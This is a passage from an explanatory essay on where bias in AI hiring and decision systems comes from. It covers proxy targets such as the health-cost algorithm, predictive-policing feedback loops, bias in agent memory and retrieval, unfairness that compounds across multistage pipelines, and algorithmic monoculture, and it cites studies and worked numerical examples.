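- If an employer changes the workflow and keeps the model, the disparity should change. The prediction fails if the employer widens the search and drops the instruction about career gaps, and the gap between groups stays the same.
- Replacing only the model should leave much of the gap in place.
- The same model should produce different disparities at different employers, even when the applicants are similar.
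- More data should help when a model has seen too few people from a group, and do little when the ratings it learns from are skewed.
- A guarantee about a model's recommendations should break down when reviewers accept them more readily for one group than for another.
- When an agent's memory holds skewed records, clearing them should reduce the disparity without any change to the weights.
- On the institutional version, the benefits of a technical repair should fade or shrink unless the organisation's aims change. A lasting improvement in an otherwise unchanged organisation would count against it.

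An employer could measure these effects by running four versions of the hiring agent, each combining the old or new model with the old or new workflow. Suppose the original gap in selection rates is 12 percentage points, and that changing only the model reduces it to 9, changing only the workflow to 5, and changing both to 4.

In this invented case, installing the new model removes 3 points if the employer does it first, but only 1 if the workflow has already changed. Changing the workflow removes 7 points if done first and 5 if done second. The model's share of the bias therefore has no single value, but an employer who could make only one change would still remove more bias by changing the workflow.

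## How the choice of target and the system's own actions bias its data

Errors in its records can make an AI system unfair, but accurate records can too. A company's file on its past staff could be correct in every line and still mislead a hiring agent because it records who stayed two years but not who did good work. The file also covers only the people the company hired. Both gaps result from decisions about what to record and whom to hire, and checking the entries would not uncover either.

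### A program that predicted cost instead of sickness

The best-documented case is the medical program that Mullainathan and his colleagues examined. US health systems use programs like it to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these programs score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

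Although the program did not use race, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

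The manufacturer had trained the program to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A fairness test that compared predicted with actual costs would have detected almost no bias. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes.

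An invented example shows why a better model would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and $1,600 on patients in another. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a patient from the first group with four conditions and a patient from the second with five. If *s* is a group's spending per condition and *R* is the predicted cost, then

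number of conditions = *R* / *s*,

so the group with the lower *s* is sicker at every score. The weights contain no mistake that a developer could find and correct, because they predict exactly what the developer asked for. Any change that made the second group's scores reflect its sickness would make the cost predictions worse.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The top patients under the chronic conditions target accounted for less of all costs than those under the total cost target (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but for more of all active chronic conditions (14.8% compared with 10.5%).

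Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that ignored doctors' judgment and picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build this prototype into a later version of the product.

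### How patrols produce the records that direct them

A bad target can do harm the first time anyone uses the system. A feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data behind its later decisions, takes longer. Predictive policing software sends patrols to places with many recorded incidents, and patrols record incidents in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the process to one police officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls, which stand for the incidents on record. Each day follows the same rule:

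1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. This happens with probability λA in district A and λB in district B.

Suppose the districts have the same amount of crime, but past records give A six balls and B four. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the officer finds a crime on every visit (a lower rate only slows the changes). The chance of going to A on the first day is 6/10, or 60%. If the officer goes there, the chance rises to 7/11, or 64%. After a second visit to A it is 8/12, or 67%, and if the next visit is to B, it drops to 8/13, or 62%.

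The right answer is 50%, but nothing in the rule pulls the urn towards it. Averaged over both possible draws, A's expected share after the first day is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly where it started. In the long run the share settles at a random value from a beta distribution, which here has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. One city might end up sending its officer to A 45% of the time and an identical city 75%, and each would have years of records that seemed to justify its choice.

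Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in B. Writing *n*A and *n*B for the numbers of balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

*n*BλB / (*n*AλA + *n*BλB).

When B has half the balls, its expected share of new balls is 52.4%, which is correct. When B has 60% of the balls, that share rises to 62.3%, and when B has 90%, it rises to 90.8%. B's expected share of new balls is always slightly higher than its share of the existing ones, so its overall share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%.

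When the rates are this close, the loop runs slowly. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average course, B needs about 350 billion recorded incidents to reach a 90% share. The loop runs faster when the rates differ more or when the software discards old records, because recent patrols then make up more of the data. One simulation used estimated drug-crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day for two districts of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Within 1,000 days, the officer was patrolling only the district with the higher rate, which should have received 56.7% of the patrols.

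Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball before adding an incident to the urn, and adding the incident only if that ball differs in colour from the first. If B holds 90% of the balls, this discards 90% of the incidents found in B and only 10% of those found in A. If B's share is *p*, the urn gains a ball for B with probability *p*λB(1 − *p*) and a ball for A with probability (1 − *p*)λA*p*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λB to λA whatever the urn already contains. When the researchers applied a similar filter to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions fluctuated widely around the correct ratio. They changed only the records going into the program and left its model unchanged.

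Residents also report crimes, including crimes in A when the officer is in B. These reports keep A from vanishing from the records, but they don't end the loop, because patrols still add extra incidents wherever they go. If the urn gives equal weight to reported and discovered incidents, the paper's formula gives B a share of 53.6% in the 10%-and-11% example, barely above the correct 52.4%. It gives the busier of the two Oakland districts about 60%. The simulated PredPol seemed to remain vulnerable even with many reports. All these figures depend on the assumption that residents report crime in proportion to how much of it there is. As Ensign and colleagues acknowledge, real reporting varies by area and type of crime, and their correction might then fail.

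### Loops outside the urn

The Oakland tests used simulated crime, so they show how the software would behave, not how it affected residents. Research on lending uses real applicants. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, found that women rejected by a mortgage model would have to change more than rejected men to get approval, even when the model met standard fairness criteria. If one applicant must raise her income by $400 and another by only $200, the first is less likely to reapply successfully. If she doesn't, the lender never learns whether she would have repaid. Fang and colleagues argue that these differences can compound over time, but they did not follow applicants to see whether this happens.

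They also cite a 2025 study which found that algorithms trained on past human decisions can reduce bias and pass it on at the same time. The result depends on market conditions and on how decisions feed back into later training data. An auditor who finds such a loop therefore has reason to keep measuring, but can't assume that the loop makes bias worse.

Some feedback loops work by changing people's judgment. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites work by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated exposure to biased AI output changed people's judgments and amplified bias over time. If recruiters learn from an agent's rankings in this way, their ratings will carry the agent's bias, and those ratings may become the target for a later model.

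### Agents that read their own records

A hiring agent can create a feedback loop without anyone retraining its model, because it consults its logs before acting. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) studies hiring assistants that learn a recruiter's procedures from earlier sessions. It reports no test of bias, but its rules for human reviewers show how easily a log can be misread. When a recruiter's approach to a candidate fails and the search changes, reviewers are not allowed to conclude from the rejection alone that the recruiter relaxed a particular preference. An agent with looser standards might decide that a recruiter dislikes career gaps after she rejects two candidates for other reasons. It would then stop showing her people with career gaps, and her later choices would seem to confirm the rule.

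Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, measured the effect of biased memories on decisions. They combined six models with three memory systems and ran each combination through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. The user asked ordinary test questions, but a second model had wrapped up to 30% of them in a prejudiced story, such as a complaint about a bad experience with some group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the agent score people from 0 to 100 in matched scenarios that differed only in a trait such as race, age or disability. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores.

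After 80 exchanges, the spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 had grown by 5.65 points with the memory system Mem0, but by only 1.72 with another, Letta. The model was the same, so the difference came from how each memory system stored and retrieved past exchanges. The best choice of memory system also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 3 drifted by 0.72 points with Mem0 and by 2.43 with a third system, LangMem. Some models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly drifted.

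When the stories concerned a single kind of bias, bias also increased in about 70% of the tests on unrelated traits. Stories about age often reduced other biases instead, perhaps because they made the agent focus on efficiency. The user introduced the prejudice in all of these runs, so the experiment shows that memory can preserve and spread a bias, but not that an agent can generate one from its own decisions.

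*Memory Contagion* comes closer to a loop within the system. An agent wrote four answers to each of 20 questions, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which to store. A second agent, whose evaluator had no such preference, read the stored answers and began to write longer ones. This happened with an older DeepSeek model but not with a newer one or with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the Claude result comes from a single run. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not pass to the second agent in any of 15 controlled runs. The experiment tested style, not bias about social groups, but it gives some support to the model-centred view, because replacing the model removed the problem while the biased memories stayed in place.

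Even accurate memories can cause disparities. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user's profile to memory significantly changed 11 of 15 models' scores on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. Answers changed more often for users with disadvantaged profiles.

### What retrieved documents do to a fixed model

Agents also retrieve information from documents that other people wrote. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested 16 models with questions that the text did not answer. For example, a passage might say that a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the question might ask which of them was the secretary. The only unbiased answer is "unknown". The researchers scored each model as its percentage of stereotyped answers minus its percentage of anti-stereotyped ones, then repeated the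 test with the same model and different documents.

With stereotyped documents, the gender bias score rose for all 16 models, and for ten of them the change was clearly larger than the margin of error. GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 without documents, 14.5 with stereotyped ones, and 4.5 with documents expressing the opposite stereotypes. One large Qwen model rose from almost zero to 12.2. The effect was much smaller when the passage contained the answer. The documents were also blunter than most company files, with sentences such as "women don't know how to drive". A hiring agent is therefore most at risk when a résumé contains little information and the agent relies on whatever else it finds.

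Ordinary documents had more varied effects. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models access to Wikipedia or web pages and measured how often they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, agreed with 2.3% of them on its own and with 40.7% or 57.1% when given web pages, depending on the search method. For the larger Llama 3 70B, agreement fell from 5.9% to 3.3% or 4.7%. GPT-4o-mini also improved. Because the effect of the same pages depended on the model, an employer cannot judge how its documents will affect bias without knowing which model will use them.

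### Technical fixes and who can make them

People who locate bias in the model can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a new target, a filter on incoming records and a different memory system are all technical fixes. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly concluded that biases of this kind are fixable, after changing the target while keeping the manufacturer's data and training process. The filter that Ensign and colleagues propose is a small piece of code.

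Technical tools can also help with choosing a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one such tool, AEquity, on the health-cost case. With 1,024 patient records, it could identify the least biased of three candidate targets. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) use records of actual decisions to try to recover the decision each person deserved. Their method needs three main assumptions. First, the deserved decision must not depend on group membership once relevant qualifications are known. Second, unfairness must run in one direction, so that no one in the disadvantaged group got an undeserved favour and no one in the advantaged group got an undeserved rejection. Third, the data must include an indicator of merit that has no influence on how unfairly the decision-makers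 behaved. Because nobody can observe the deserved decision, the records alone cannot confirm these assumptions, and a hiring manager and a rejected applicant may well disagree about them.

Ma and colleagues had a second model check for biased memories and attach warnings. This cut the growth in bias by roughly half when DeepSeek-V3.1 did the checking. Results were inconsistent with a small Llama model as the checker, and in three of the six combinations of model and memory system, bias grew faster than with no checking. Instructing the agent to stay neutral helped less. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala found that further training of the model reduced bias from retrieved documents more reliably than prompts did, though this changes the model's weights when the bias started in the documents.

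So the reply shows that engineers can make many of the repairs, but not that the engineers responsible for the model can decide to make them. In the medical case, researchers found the problem and hospitals acted on the scores, but only the manufacturer could change the target in its product, and it had reasons to keep the old one. The program was meant partly to reduce costs, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A manufacturer that switched to predicting health would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

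Authority is even more divided in hiring. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) traces how gender bias could enter a recruitment system through the client with the vacancy, the recruiter, the text-matching model, and the scoring rules. An effective fix to the text-matching model closes only one of these routes, since the recruiter can still misread what the vacancy requires and the client still makes the final choice. With a hiring agent, the deployer usually writes the target into the instructions, while the vendor designs the memory and decides what the agent logs by default. The developer of the underlying model may control none of this, and applicants have no say in it.

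Choosing a better target is sometimes the wrong remedy. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 article in which Kusner and Loftus warn that more accurate predictive policing would leave many of the ethical problems of criminal justice unsolved. Their warning signs include that ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the data and that earlier remedies failed because people changed their behaviour in response. In such cases, they argue, an algorithmic fix would cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

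### Keeping the model and changing the records

The direct test is to hold the model fixed, change the target or the logging rule, and measure the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues came close to this when they changed the target. But a scoring program needs new weights for each target, so they could hold only the inputs and the training method constant. An agent that takes its target from written instructions allows a cleaner experiment because its weights can stay the same. An employer could tell one copy of the hiring agent to look for people likely to stay two years, and another to look for people likely to do well on a sample of the work. Two other copies could share a target but keep different logs, one recording every decision a recruiter makes and the other only how well new staff perform.

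The employer would have to run the copies through several rounds of hiring, because a feedback loop has no effect in the first round. It would also need to interview a small random sample of the people each copy rejects. Otherwise its records would again cover only the people the agent selected, and it would know each group's selection rate but not how many qualified applicants from each group the agent rejected.

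If the gap between groups stays at 12 percentage points under every target and every log, something else is causing it, perhaps the model or the pool of candidates. If the gap shrinks under a different target or log while the model's weights stay the same, the employer can reduce it without replacing the model. The results on memory and retrieval suggest repeating the experiment with a second model, because a log that biases one model may have no effect on another.

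## Whether fair components make a fair system

An employer could test each part of a hiring agent separately, find each one acceptable and still turn away one group far more often than another. Suppose 1,600 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs. The agent puts them through a résumé screen, an online test, a recorded interview and a final choice. At each stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 45% of those from group B.

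| Stage | Left in A | Left in B | Impact ratio at this stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Online test | 400 | 324 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Recorded interview | 200 | 146 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Final choice | 100 | 66 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

If each of four stages has a ratio of 0.9, every stage meets the 0.8 threshold, but the whole process fails because the ratios multiply to about 0.66. For four equal stages to reach 0.8 overall, each would need a ratio of about 0.95.

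The hiring agent's overall ratio of 0.70 could come from four stages with a ratio of about 0.91 each, and no single stage would appear to be the cause. If the employer replaced a biased model at one stage and that stage's ratio rose to 1, the overall ratio would rise only to about 0.77. But if one biased model caused the gap at all four stages, fixing it would close the whole gap.

### When later stages reuse the same information

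The table uses pass rates among the people who reached each stage, and ratios measured that way always multiply. If a vendor instead tests each component on all applicants, the overall result depends on whether the components pass the same people. For example, the résumé screen and the online test might each pass 50% of A and 45% of B when tested on everyone.

- If the online test reuses the information in the résumé, it may pass exactly the people the screen passed. Then 50% of A and 45% of B get through both, and the ratio stays at 0.90 however many such stages the employer adds.
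- If test results are unrelated to screening results within each group, 25% of A and about 20% of B get through, a ratio of 0.81.
- If the two components pass the same people from A but different people from B, half of A gets through and nobody from B does.

The vendor's figures for the two components would be the same each time. If an agent reads the same résumé four times with the same model, the gap will probably stay close to its original size. The gap can grow more when the agent gathers new evidence at each stage, or shrink more if that evidence favours B.

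### Which standard each stage uses

Under equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people, the ratios between groups can multiply in the same way. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies a flexible version of this standard. A decision satisfies (1 + ε)-equal opportunity if the minority group's true positive rate is at least 1 + ε times the majority's. An employer might set ε above zero to compensate for a known bias. A qualified person's chance of getting a job is their chance of getting an interview multiplied by their chance of being hired after it. So if the minority group's rate is at least 1 + ε times the majority's at the interview stage and at least 1 + δ times at the hiring stage, it is at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's over the whole process.

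In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified as groups, compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. With no preference, the company would expect to hire 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, the expected numbers become 1.5 and 0.5. Applying the same preference at the hiring stage instead gives the same result. But if the company favours minority applicants for interviews and the hiring panel is then a third as likely to choose them as majority applicants, the numbers return to 1.8 and 0.2.

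This multiplication works only if both stages agree on who counts as qualified. Suppose each group contains 100 people who could do the job, but 80 of those in A have a good résumé and only 60 of those in B do, perhaps because the others were never shown how to write one. The agent interviews everyone with a good résumé, and the employer hires every capable person it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet a capable person in A has an 80% chance of being hired, while a capable person in B has a 60% chance. As Bower and colleagues point out, a later stage can't always repair this. If only one or two minority candidates reach the interview, hiring them all may not be enough.

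Fair stages make a fair system when they all meet the same standard exactly. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) call a process locally fair if the groups pass at equal rates at every stage, and globally fair if only the final rates must be equal. They prove that every locally fair process is also globally fair, whether the rates cover all applicants or only the good ones, because the ratio of the groups' pass rates is 1 at every stage and multiplying these ratios still gives 1. A tolerance such as the 0.8 rule gives no such guarantee, since four stages at 0.8 produce an overall ratio of 0.41.

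Requiring exact fairness at every stage can make selection less accurate. Emelianov and colleagues split three standard datasets, on income, reoffending and credit, into two artificial stages. They compared the best selection that was fair at each stage (local fairness) with the best that had to be fair only in its final result (global fairness). In some cases, the share of selected people who were good choices was 1.6 times as high under global fairness. They suggest that a locally fair procedure has to select cautiously early on, when there is little information about each person, while a globally fair one can compensate later. However, the globally fair procedure sometimes passed one group through the first stage at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than another group's. The researchers also assumed that the decision-maker knows exactly how each feature relates to quality and that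 the data contain no bias, which few employers could claim.

### When people compete with one another

Group averages can look fine while two similar people get very different treatment. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, therefore work mainly with individual fairness. For each task, a number *D*(*u*, *v*) between 0 and 1 expresses how much two people differ in ways that matter. The gap between their chances of success must not exceed it:

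|*p*u − *p*v| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Two equally qualified applicants have a distance of zero, so they must have the same chance.

Dwork and Ilvento's first theorem concerns different tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. A recruiter bids for each of two equally qualified women 50% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for one of them, a new mother, 80% of the time and for the other 20% of the time, and the seller always wins when both bid. The mother then has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5) of seeing the job advertisement, while the other woman has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). This happens even though the recruiter treats them identically and the seller has a legitimate reason to prefer the mother. Dwork and Ilvento prove that any rule for choosing between competing bids will produce this kind of unfairness for some pair of individually fair bidders.

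If the recruiter notices that too few women see the advertisement, bidding more for women in general may equalise the figures for men and women. But mothers will still see it less often, and a recruiter who is not allowed to ask about children cannot check this. Dwork and Ilvento propose drawing lots for the slot before anyone bids. If a fair coin decides, each woman sees the job advertisement 25% of the time, although the slot stays empty more often. A hiring agent that fills several vacancies at once could create the same problem if it considers each candidate for only one of them.

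The gap can grow much larger when people drop out between stages and the later stage compares those who remain. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company gives similar applicants similar chances of being hired and similar teammates similar chances of promotion. Suppose it always places each minority recruit with a more qualified majority colleague, perhaps as a mentor. The minority recruits will then seldom be the best on their teams, while equally able people on weaker teams are promoted.

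An extreme case shows why there is no limit. Suppose a company divides its applicants into two teams and tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. It later promotes everyone if it hired the first team and nobody if it hired the second. Every applicant has a 50% chance of being hired, and teammates always get the same treatment. Yet a recruit from the first team is certain of promotion, while an equally able recruit from the second has no chance. The distance *D* between them is zero, so no multiple of *D* can account for the difference in their chances of promotion.

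An auditor who checks hiring and promotion separately will find nothing wrong, because the hiring audit compares chances of joining, which are equal, and the promotion audit compares people on the same team. Neither compares people on different teams. The unfairness is smaller when everyone goes through two independent checks and nobody's result depends on who else is competing, because the gap in the chance of passing both is at most the sum of the gaps at each.

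A hiring agent that reads résumés in batches of twenty and keeps the best two from each has the same weakness. If it sorts the batches by source, a good candidate from a strong source faces tougher competition than an equally good candidate from a weak one. Dwork and colleagues give two ways to prevent this. The later stage can judge each person independently of the others, in which case a fair first stage is enough. Alternatively, the first stage can give similar people similar chances of facing similar competition. Its designer then needs to know roughly how much later scores may vary with the competition, but not the exact scoring rule. The simplest fix for the hiring agent is to score each résumé on its own against a fixed standard.

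Testing the process from end to end would also catch the unfairness. But it wouldn't show which stage to change, and the employer would have to repeat the test after changing any of them.

These theorems prove that fair components can form an unfair system, but they don't measure how often this happens. Dwork and Ilvento cite one real case, where an advertising campaign meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some people's attention. In the dispute over where bias lies, the theorems settle one narrow point in favour of the system-centred view, which is that a model's own test results cannot guarantee that a process using it is fair.

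### Many employers, one vendor

Fair employers can produce an unfair market, even though a rejected applicant can usually try another employer and one acceptance may be enough. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, each employer accepts everyone in group B with a 75% chance, half of group A with a 100% chance, and the other half with a 50% chance. Both groups average 75% on one application, but after two, 93.75% of B and only 87.5% of A have at least one acceptance. Dwork and Ilvento find that adding a fair employer keeps the market fair under demanding conditions. This holds if the existing employers together already give applicants a fair chance of at least one acceptance, that chance is at least 50% for everyone, and the new employer also accepts everyone with a probability of at least 50%.

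Those figures assume that employers decide independently. Under monoculture, many organisations decide with the same or closely related models, so applying to a second employer may add little to an applicant's chances. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this from real applicants. It uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

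Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers typically reject the rest.

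Before using each model, pymetrics tried to remove bias from it. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. But 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference too large to attribute to chance, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. An average over many employers can hide disparities that run in opposite directions, as it would if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. These results cover only the minority of applicants who stated their race.

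Bommasani and colleagues measured how often applicants got no recommendation from any position they applied to. Their baseline was how often the same positions would all have rejected if each had judged a different, randomly chosen applicant. The observed rate exceeded this baseline at every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because the researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate. The figure for ten applications is less certain, since only 522 people made exactly ten, and 4% of them is about 21 people.

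The shared games probably explain much of the agreement. Twelve of them are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Shared models matter less because, although 42 models served more than one company, very few people applied to two companies that used the same one.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran their calculation on the field experiment with fictitious applicants that Gao and colleagues had copied, and the observed rates stayed close to the baseline. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% got no callback, compared with an expected 57.7%. Among those with fifteen, 1.9% got none, compared with an expected 1.6%. The researchers suggest that the extra agreement may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

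The field experiment used fictitious applicants who were about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability. This difference weakens the comparison, because even employers with entirely separate methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of ability, so nobody can tell how much of the extra agreement comes from the shared vendor.

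Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with each of 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying to a random selection of the positions that similar applicants had tried. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every position below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

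### Different models with the same errors

Employers might avoid this problem by buying from different vendors, but only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Employers may therefore get less variety from different vendors as models improve.

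In the same study, 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated a market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers decided independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, since 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003. If all 20 used the same model, they would choose the same people, and 75% would get no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent decisions.

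Some of that agreement is desirable, because 20 sensible recruiters would also reject an accountant who applied to be a nurse. To separate shared mistakes from justified agreement, Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with their own ratings of 450 résumé-job pairs, and found that the models tended to differ from the human rating in the same direction. However, if the human rating was wrong, accurate models would all appear to make the same error.

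The newer study by Bone and colleagues, which found a penalty for older applicants, also measured how many candidates lose across nearly all models. It counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of ten models preferred a rival more than half the time. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded, and if they had agreed perfectly, about half would have been. The actual share rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards.

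Most of this increase came from the models agreeing more about who was the better candidate. After post-training, their choices depended more on skills, past jobs and degree subjects, as employers want. But their biases also became more alike, and the exclusion rate reached 20.1% for applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. The models read short generated profiles and chose between only two people, so these percentages don't predict exclusion from real jobs. The gap between age groups is more informative, because the older and younger versions of each candidate were otherwise identical.

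### The case in favour of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to monoculture are mistaken or too strong. They focus on who gets a job, because passing a screen often does little for someone who is later rejected. They also consider the most extreme case, in which every employer ranks all candidates with the same algorithm and hires from the top. They reason that if this case is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

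Their main argument is that monoculture can change the number of people left without a job only by changing how many jobs employers fill. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, and every employer ranks them with the same algorithm. Once the first employer hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next employer's top choice, and so on, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. Ten people end up without a job, as they would if every employer used a different algorithm.

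Monoculture, where every employer uses the same algorithm, could still change which people miss out. Critics worry that one biased algorithm could shut out a whole group, whereas 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that when algorithms vary, people can lose without coming last anywhere. A candidate whom all 90 employers rank second may get nothing if each employer has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any set of ten people is equally likely to be left out under either arrangement. If we know that every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is worse for groups, but if we know that none of them does, variety carries the greater risk.

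Another objection is that monoculture gives some people no chance, while variety gives nearly everyone some chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates do not all have equal claims to a job, so fairness may not require a lottery among them. Even if fairness does require chances in proportion to merit, a system that gives some people no chance could come closer to those proportions than one that gives everyone a chance of the wrong size.

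They also argue that monoculture would not necessarily exclude the same people every year. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The employers hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still without a job. If the employers shared one ranking, the person left without a job would change whenever the lowest-ranked candidate changed. A good algorithm would also take new qualifications into account, so candidates could improve their position.

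Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned about the information lost when employers share one algorithm. Several employers who make independent mistakes can together identify better candidates than one equally accurate algorithm. But a shared algorithm could combine all their judgments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm selected the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining everyone's data may be impractical, but they expect competition to limit the harm, because an employer can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

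They are most persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm may stop exploring. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, the algorithm may rank that person lower and never correct the mistake. In simulations of repeated choices between two options, separate groups that did not share information identified the better option more reliably than one group that shared everything.

### Testing the defence against the data

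The evidence so far does not refute the argument from numbers, because none of these studies observed who got a job. The pymetrics data cover recommendations, and the simulation by Kim and colleagues covers interviews. When 20% of applicants get no interview, others get several, but each can accept only one job. Employers whose first choices have gone elsewhere might return to the people they passed over. They might also leave the vacancy open, a possibility Hedden and Raghavan mention in a footnote.

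However, the runner-up argument fits a complete ranking better than a cut-off. The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications. At the average recommendation rate, about 1,400 of those applicants would be recommended, and the employer would have little reason to consider the rest. Someone just below the cut-off at every employer does not move up when stronger candidates find jobs. Even if the total number of jobs stays the same, that person will not be recommended until the software scores them differently.

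Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that if one employer's results go straight to the next, a rejected applicant cannot do better by trying harder. They dismiss it partly because it targets a "caricatured monoculture" that judges people only on traits they cannot change. Yet pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. Its models weighed the results differently for each position, but during that time a new qualification or more practice did not affect the results they used.

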